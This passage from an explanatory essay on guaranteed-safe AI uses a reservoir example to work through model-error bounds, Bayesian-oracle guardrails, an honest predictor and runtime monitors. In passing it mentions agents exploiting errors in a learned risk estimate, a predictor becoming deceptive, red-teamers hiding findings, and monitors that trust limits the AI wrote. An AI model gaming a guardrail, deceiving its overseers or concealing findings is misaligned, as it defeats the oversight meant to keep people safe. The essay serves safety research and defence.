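With $\epsilon$ at 1 in 10,000, this is 0.9976 for the 24-hour plan but only about 0.42 for a year of hourly steps. The length of the step also matters. If the same limit applied to each day instead of each hour, the figure for a year would be 0.96.

### What the error rate has to mean

The formula multiplies the chances that the model gets each hour right, *given that it got every earlier hour right*, so an error rate worked out in advance for each hour separately isn't enough. Suppose a valve seal is certain to fail within its first 10,000 hours and is equally likely to fail in any of them. On the day of installation, the chance that it will fail in any particular hour is 1 in 10,000. Putting that rate into the formula gives a 0.42 chance that the seal survives the first year, but the true chance is 1 − 8,760/10,000, or about 0.12. The risk rises as the seal ages, and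 if it has lasted until the final hour of the year, its chance of failing in that hour is about 1 in 1,240. Engineers who know only the separate hourly rates have to use the weaker bound $1-n\epsilon$, which here falls to zero after 10,000 hours.

The error rate must also hold for the plans the AI chooses, because a planner tends to pick plans that the model is wrong about. The model makes no errors on the operators' records but is wrong in every hour with eight valve movements. If engineers have a separate error limit for each kind of hour, they can multiply the probabilities of no error across the hours. With 23 ordinary hours at an error limit of 1 in 10,000 and one busy hour at 1 in 10, the plan is safe with probability at least about 0.90, and nearly all of the risk comes from the busy hour.

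The engineers may also be unsure of $\epsilon$. If they are 95 per cent sure that it is at most 1 in 10,000 and can say nothing about the remaining 5 per cent, they can be only 0.95 × 0.9976, or about 94.8 per cent, sure of the day's plan. Making $\epsilon$ ten times smaller would raise that figure by only 0.2 percentage points.

The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because it counts every error as a disaster. When the water is at 94, a flood takes two hours with the valve shut. There are 276 ways to choose two hours out of 24. If the chance of an error stayed at 1 in 10,000 regardless of earlier errors, the chance of two errors would be at most 276 in 100 million, hundreds of times smaller than the formula's 0.24 per cent. But a single two-hour jam would cause both errors. To use the lower figure, the engineers would need to know how often the model is wrong *after* an error, which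 the formula doesn't require.

### How small errors add up

The formula also works for a probabilistic model. Suppose that in every situation the plan can reach, the model's probability for any event in the next hour is within $\epsilon$ of the true one. Over $n$ hours, the real probability of a flood can then exceed the model's by at most $1-(1-\epsilon)^n$, which is slightly less than $n\epsilon$. In the earlier version of the model, where the valve sticks with probability 1 in 2,500 an hour, the plan with eight adjustments had a daily flood risk of 0.96 per cent and met the 1 per cent limit. Allowing for a model error of 1 in 10,000 an hour adds 0.24 percentage points, which puts the plan over the limit.

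Other errors are tiny but occur every hour. Let $e_t$ be the gap between the real and the predicted water level after $t$ hours, and suppose the model adds a fresh error of at most $\delta$ each hour. Then

$$e_{t+1} \le L\,e_t + \delta,$$

where $L$ is the share of an existing gap that carries over to the next hour. If water simply stays where it is, $L = 1$, and an hourly error of 0.1 units grows to at most 2.4 units in a day. If higher water drains faster, errors partly correct themselves, and with $L = 0.9$ the gap never reaches 1 unit. If higher water pushes debris into the outlet and slows the release, errors feed on themselves, and with $L = 1.1$ the gap can reach 8.8 units in a day.

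The engineers can build such a bound into the verifier by lowering the flood limit as the day goes on. With $L = 1$, the predicted level must stay below 99.9 after one hour, 99.8 after two and 97.6 after 24. A plan that holds the water at 94 passes, but one that holds it at 98 passes for the first 20 hours only. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* proposes using error bounds this way to decide how far ahead an agent may plan. It also warns that current estimates of the error are conservative and often assume that the data never change.

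Shorter plans reduce the build-up of error. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited time, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. If the plant measures the water and verifies a new plan every morning, the gap starts again from the gauge's error instead of growing all year. But daily verification doesn't make rare, sudden errors less likely. The year still contains 8,760 hours, and the chance of getting through them without an error is still only guaranteed to be at least 0.42.

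### Putting the doubt into the model

Instead of correcting the result afterwards, the engineers can widen the model until it covers their doubts, then ask for a proof that holds in every case. An *interval Markov decision process* gives a range for each transition probability instead of a single number. A *robust* Markov decision process allows any set of probability distributions. In the usual version of both, the verifier works backwards from the end of the day and assumes the worst at every step:

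$$F_t(s) = \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}(s,a_t)} \sum_{s'} P(s')\,F_{t+1}(s').$$

$F_t(s)$ is the highest possible probability of a flood if the reservoir is in state $s$ at hour $t$, $a_t$ is the plan's action, and $\mathcal{P}(s,a_t)$ is the set of distributions the model allows for the next state. Once a flood has happened, $F$ is 1.

Suppose the engineers know only that the valve's probability of sticking in any given hour is at most 1 in 500. In the worst case it is 1 in 500 every hour, which gives a daily risk of 4.7 per cent. That exceeds the limit of 1 per cent, so the verifier rejects the plan. To meet the limit, the engineers have to lower the bound to about 1 in 2,400. By the $3/n$ formula, that takes roughly 7,200 hours of bench testing without a jam, or a month with ten valves running day and night.

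If engineers have no evidence for any range, they can use a nondeterministic model instead. Ammann wants ARIA's modelling tools to handle probabilities and nondeterminism together. The programme's 2024 thesis suggests an adversarial search for the worst outcome when a model is too large for an exact worst-case calculation. A time-limited search may miss the worst outcome, so its result is weaker than a proof.

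Suppose the red team has reported the jam, and the engineers change the model so that the valve can stick shut on the seventh or any later movement in an hour. Rain adds 4 units an hour from hour 15, and the plan releases the same amount. The table compares this change with other ways of treating the valve, showing for each the highest water level at the start of hour 15 from which the verifier would accept the plan.

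| How the certificate treats the valve | One movement in hour 15 | Eight movements in hour 15 |
|---|---|---|
| It always works | 100 | 100 |
| It may stick after six movements, for up to two hours | 100 | 92 |
| It may stick after six movements, for the rest of the day | 100 | 60 |
| It may stick at any time, for the rest of the day | 60 | 60 |
| The specification forbids more than two movements an hour | 100 | Never accepted |

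The second row is the most useful. It blocks the plan that caused the flood, with the water at 94, but still allows frequent adjustments when the reservoir has room. It also blocks some plans that would have been safe. If a repair crew is at the valve and can free it in an hour, eight movements from a level of 94 would bring the water to 98 at most, but the verifier rejects the plan because the model assumes the repair takes two hours.

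### Bounds that permit nothing

Allowances that are each reasonable can together rule out every plan. Suppose the engineers allow for 1 extra unit of rain an hour, 1 extra unit an hour from the farmers upstream, a gauge error of 1 unit, and a valve that may at any time stay shut for the rest of the day. The model then has to allow for 60 units of inflow over ten hours, so there can be at most 39 units of water in store when the rain begins. If the town needs at least 50, the verifier rejects every plan.

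The model is strict partly because it allows everything to go wrong on the same day. It may also allow the same error to change direction from hour to hour. Suppose one flow meter, accurate to within 10 per cent, measures 20 units pumped into the reservoir in the morning and 20 units released in the afternoon. If the error is constant, it cancels out by evening. A robust model that applies the worst case separately at each step allows 22 units in and 18 out, which leaves the water 4 units too high. Requiring a single error for the whole day would avoid this, but would complicate the verifier's step-by-step backward calculation.

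The plant's operators can also accept a weaker guarantee, that a new policy is no worse than the existing one. *Foundation World Models* describes a method for this called safe policy improvement, which keeps every model that is consistent with the data and accepts a new policy only if it beats the existing one in all of them. A storm that floods the reservoir under any policy then no longer counts against the new one, because it counts equally against the operators' existing schedule. The established versions of this method need a lot of data and don't scale to large problems.

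### Theories weighted by evidence

A set of possible models includes far-fetched models on the same terms as well-supported ones. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes weighting each theory of the world by the evidence for it, and blocking an action if any sufficiently plausible theory predicts too high a risk of harm.

They compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. In a vote, the others may outvote the member who is right. Always following the most worried member is safe but may prevent any action at all, so the method uses the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

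Suppose the engineers start with three theories of how the valve behaves. The records then show that it moved 100 times without jamming, and never more than twice in an hour.

| Theory | Weight at the start | Weight after the records | Flood risk with eight movements at 94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The valve always works | 98.5% | 99.5% | 0 |
| It jams on the seventh movement in an hour | 0.5% | 0.5% | 100% |
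| Each movement has a 1 in 10 chance of jamming it | 1% | 0.00003% | 57% |

The records nearly eliminate the third theory but can't separate the first two, which make the same predictions for quiet hours. The weighted average of the flood risks is about 0.5 per cent, so a rule based on the average would accept the plan under a 1 per cent limit. The cautious rule rejects it because the second theory is still plausible. A bench test with eight movements would then eliminate one of the first two theories.

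To define "plausible", Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by weight and keep each one whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all the theories above it. Call the set they keep $I^\alpha$. Write $P(i^*)$ for the weight that the true theory $i^*$ had at the start, $H$ for harm, $x$ for the situation and proposed action, and $D$ for the data so far. Their main result is that if $\alpha < \delta P(i^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

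$$P(H \mid x, i^*, D) \le \max_{i \in I^\alpha} P(H \mid x, i, D)$$

at every time and for every action considered. The data need not be independent, which matters because an AI's own actions affect what it observes.

The proof works because evidence rarely counts strongly against the true theory. The chance that the true theory's weight *ever* falls below $\delta$ times its starting value is at most $\delta$. As long as the weight stays above that level, it also exceeds $\alpha$, so the true theory stays in the set and the maximum can't be lower than its prediction. If the true theory starts with a weight of 0.5 per cent and the engineers want 95 per cent confidence, $\alpha$ must be below 0.05 × 0.005, or 1 in 4,000.

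The paper also gives a weaker bound that is easier to compute. It multiplies each theory's weight by its predicted risk, takes the largest result and divides it by $\delta P(i^*)$. Here that gives 0.005/0.00025, or 20, which is useless as an upper limit on a probability.

### The true theory has to be on the list

All these results assume that the true theory has some weight at the start. If the engineers never thought of a jam, their list might contain only the first and third theories. The records would eliminate the third, the first would predict no risk, and the method would approve the plan that causes the flood. Bengio and colleagues point out that if the data are independent and the true theory is not on the list, the weights concentrate on the theories closest to the truth. But closeness is measured on the data, and the theory that the valve always works fits the operators' data perfectly.

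A larger set of theories is more likely to include the true one, but each theory in it gets less weight. If the true theory has a prior probability of one in a million, $\alpha$ must be below 1 in 20 million for 95 per cent confidence. Many odd theories then stay in the set, and some may predict disaster whatever the AI does.

Bengio and colleagues saw this trade-off in a small simulation. An agent repeatedly chose among ten options with unknown average rewards, and the game ended in an explosion if a reward exceeded a threshold. With $\alpha$ close to 0, the safety rule rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values of $\alpha$, the safety rule did about as well as a rule based on the average prediction, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

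Even a rule that used the true probabilities allowed many explosions when it permitted a 10 per cent risk per action. Over 25 actions at that risk, the chance of an explosion is $1 - 0.9^{25}$, or about 93 per cent. A guardrail at the reservoir that judged each hour separately would need an hourly limit of about 1 in 2,400 to keep the daily risk at 1 per cent.

The paper leaves several practical problems open, including how to compute the weights and how to find the most worrying plausible theory quickly enough. A learned estimate of the risk would also contain errors, and the agent proposing the actions might learn to exploit them.

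### LawZero's honest predictor

LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio announced in June 2025, is building a system called Scientist AI to act as a guardrail for AI agents, according to Fortune (2025). Scientist AI gives probabilities instead of definite answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the safety argument for it. The guardrail compares the predicted odds of harm from acting with those from abstaining. If acting raises the odds too much, the guardrail withholds the output, which can trigger a safe fallback.

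The 2026 paper asks whether such a predictor might itself become deceptive. Its training would reward the predictor only for explaining a fixed set of data, never for what happens after someone uses its predictions. The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training scores, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. To take invented numbers, if the share were one in a million and training could raise it a hundredfold, the chance of training a dangerous predictor would be at most 1 in 10,000. The paper argues that both quantities should be small but does not measure them. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026)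 presents the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, with experiments proposed to test them.

If the argument holds, it would help with red-teamers that hide what they find, but not with the jam. The guarantee is relative to what a perfect reasoner would conclude from the available data, and the paper excludes honest mistakes due to a lack of data. A predictor trained on the operators' records could honestly report that eight movements are safe.

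### Monitors that check the model in use

Since no bound covers a mechanism that everyone has overlooked, Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend a *run-time monitor*, which compares observations with the model's predictions while the system runs. If the two disagree, a trusted backup takes over from the AI.

ModelPlex, which Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer presented in 2014, derives such monitors from the model used in the safety proof. The engineers first prove that every history the model allows is safe. Before the system runs, a theorem prover turns the model into an arithmetic formula that links one measured state to the next and is true only if the model allows that change. During operation, a small program inserts the latest measurements and checks the formula. As long as the formula has been true at every step, the safety proof applies to the real system. The monitor thus tests whether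 the real history is one the model allows, which the proof checker could not do.

Mitsch and Platzer's own running example is a water tank. Its controller may choose any flow that can't overfill the tank before the controller's next turn. For the reservoir, the formula would be

$$\text{level now} = \text{level before} + (\text{inflow} - \text{release}) \times \text{time elapsed}.$$

This is a *model monitor*. When the valve jams, the formula predicts that the level will stay at 94, but the gauge shows it rising. ModelPlex can also produce a *controller monitor*, which checks each command before it takes effect. It would block any command the proof doesn't cover, but it wouldn't detect the jam, because the AI issued only certified commands. A third kind, the *prediction monitor*, checks whether a command would still be safe if the physical system deviated from the model by a limited amount.

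A gauge accurate to within 1 unit can misstate the change between two readings by up to 2 units, so the formula needs a tolerance of 2. Suppose the monitor compares readings 15 minutes apart. After the jam, the water rises by only 1 unit in that time, which is within the tolerance, so the monitor may never raise an alarm. The monitor should also compare each reading with an older one, such as the last reading before the rain.

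The monitor must not rely on limits that the AI wrote. The AI's certificate could list 100 as the upper limit for every hour, which is valid for a plan that releases as much water as the rain adds. A monitor that checked the water level against this list would raise no alarm until the level passed 100.

### When the warning comes too late

A model monitor detects an error only after it has begun to affect the measurements. For the backup to prevent a flood, the water must have enough room to rise in the meantime:

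$$g \ge d + r\,(w + b).$$

Here $g$ is the distance to the flood limit when the valve jams, $d$ is the rise that is sure to set off the alarm, $r$ is how fast the water rises, $w$ is the longest wait between readings and $b$ is the time the backup needs. With this gauge, $d$ is 4 units. If the plant reads the gauge every 15 minutes and needs half an hour to open a second outlet, $g$ must be at least 4 + 4 × 0.75, or 7 units. The plan that holds the water at 94 leaves only 6, so the warning may come too late. At 93 the backup works in time. A gauge accurate to within a quarter of a unit would reduce $d$ to 1 and make 96 safe.

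This is a large improvement on the water limit of 60 in the certificate that allows the valve to stay shut all day after six movements. To claim the improvement, the engineers have to include the monitor and the second outlet in the proof. Ammann's thesis describes certifying the main controller, the monitor and the backup controller as a single system.

Suppose the backup prevents harm after at least 99 of every 100 model errors, and the plant returns to a state the model handles correctly before the AI resumes control. The hourly chance of harm then falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million, and the probability of a year without a flood rises from at least 0.42 to at least 0.99. But the engineers now need evidence that the backup is this reliable, including after errors they haven't foreseen. A storm that fills the reservoir with debris might block both outlets, and a slipped gauge would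 prevent the monitor from detecting the rising water.

Switching everything off is often not a safe backup. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a moving self-driving car. At the reservoir, leaving the valve shut in the rain would cause the flood. The 2024 thesis instead proposes a backup policy that sacrifices performance to stay safe in a wider range of situations.

Sometimes the first sign of a model error is the harm itself, so no gauge can catch the error in time. Dalrymple and colleagues propose DNA synthesis as one application of guaranteed-safe AI, and a backup can't recall a dangerous sequence that someone has already released. In such cases, a monitor has to check the conditions under which the model is valid and act before the system leaves them, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest for self-driving cars. At the reservoir, a counter could enforce the limit of two valve movements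 an hour by handing control to the backup before the third.
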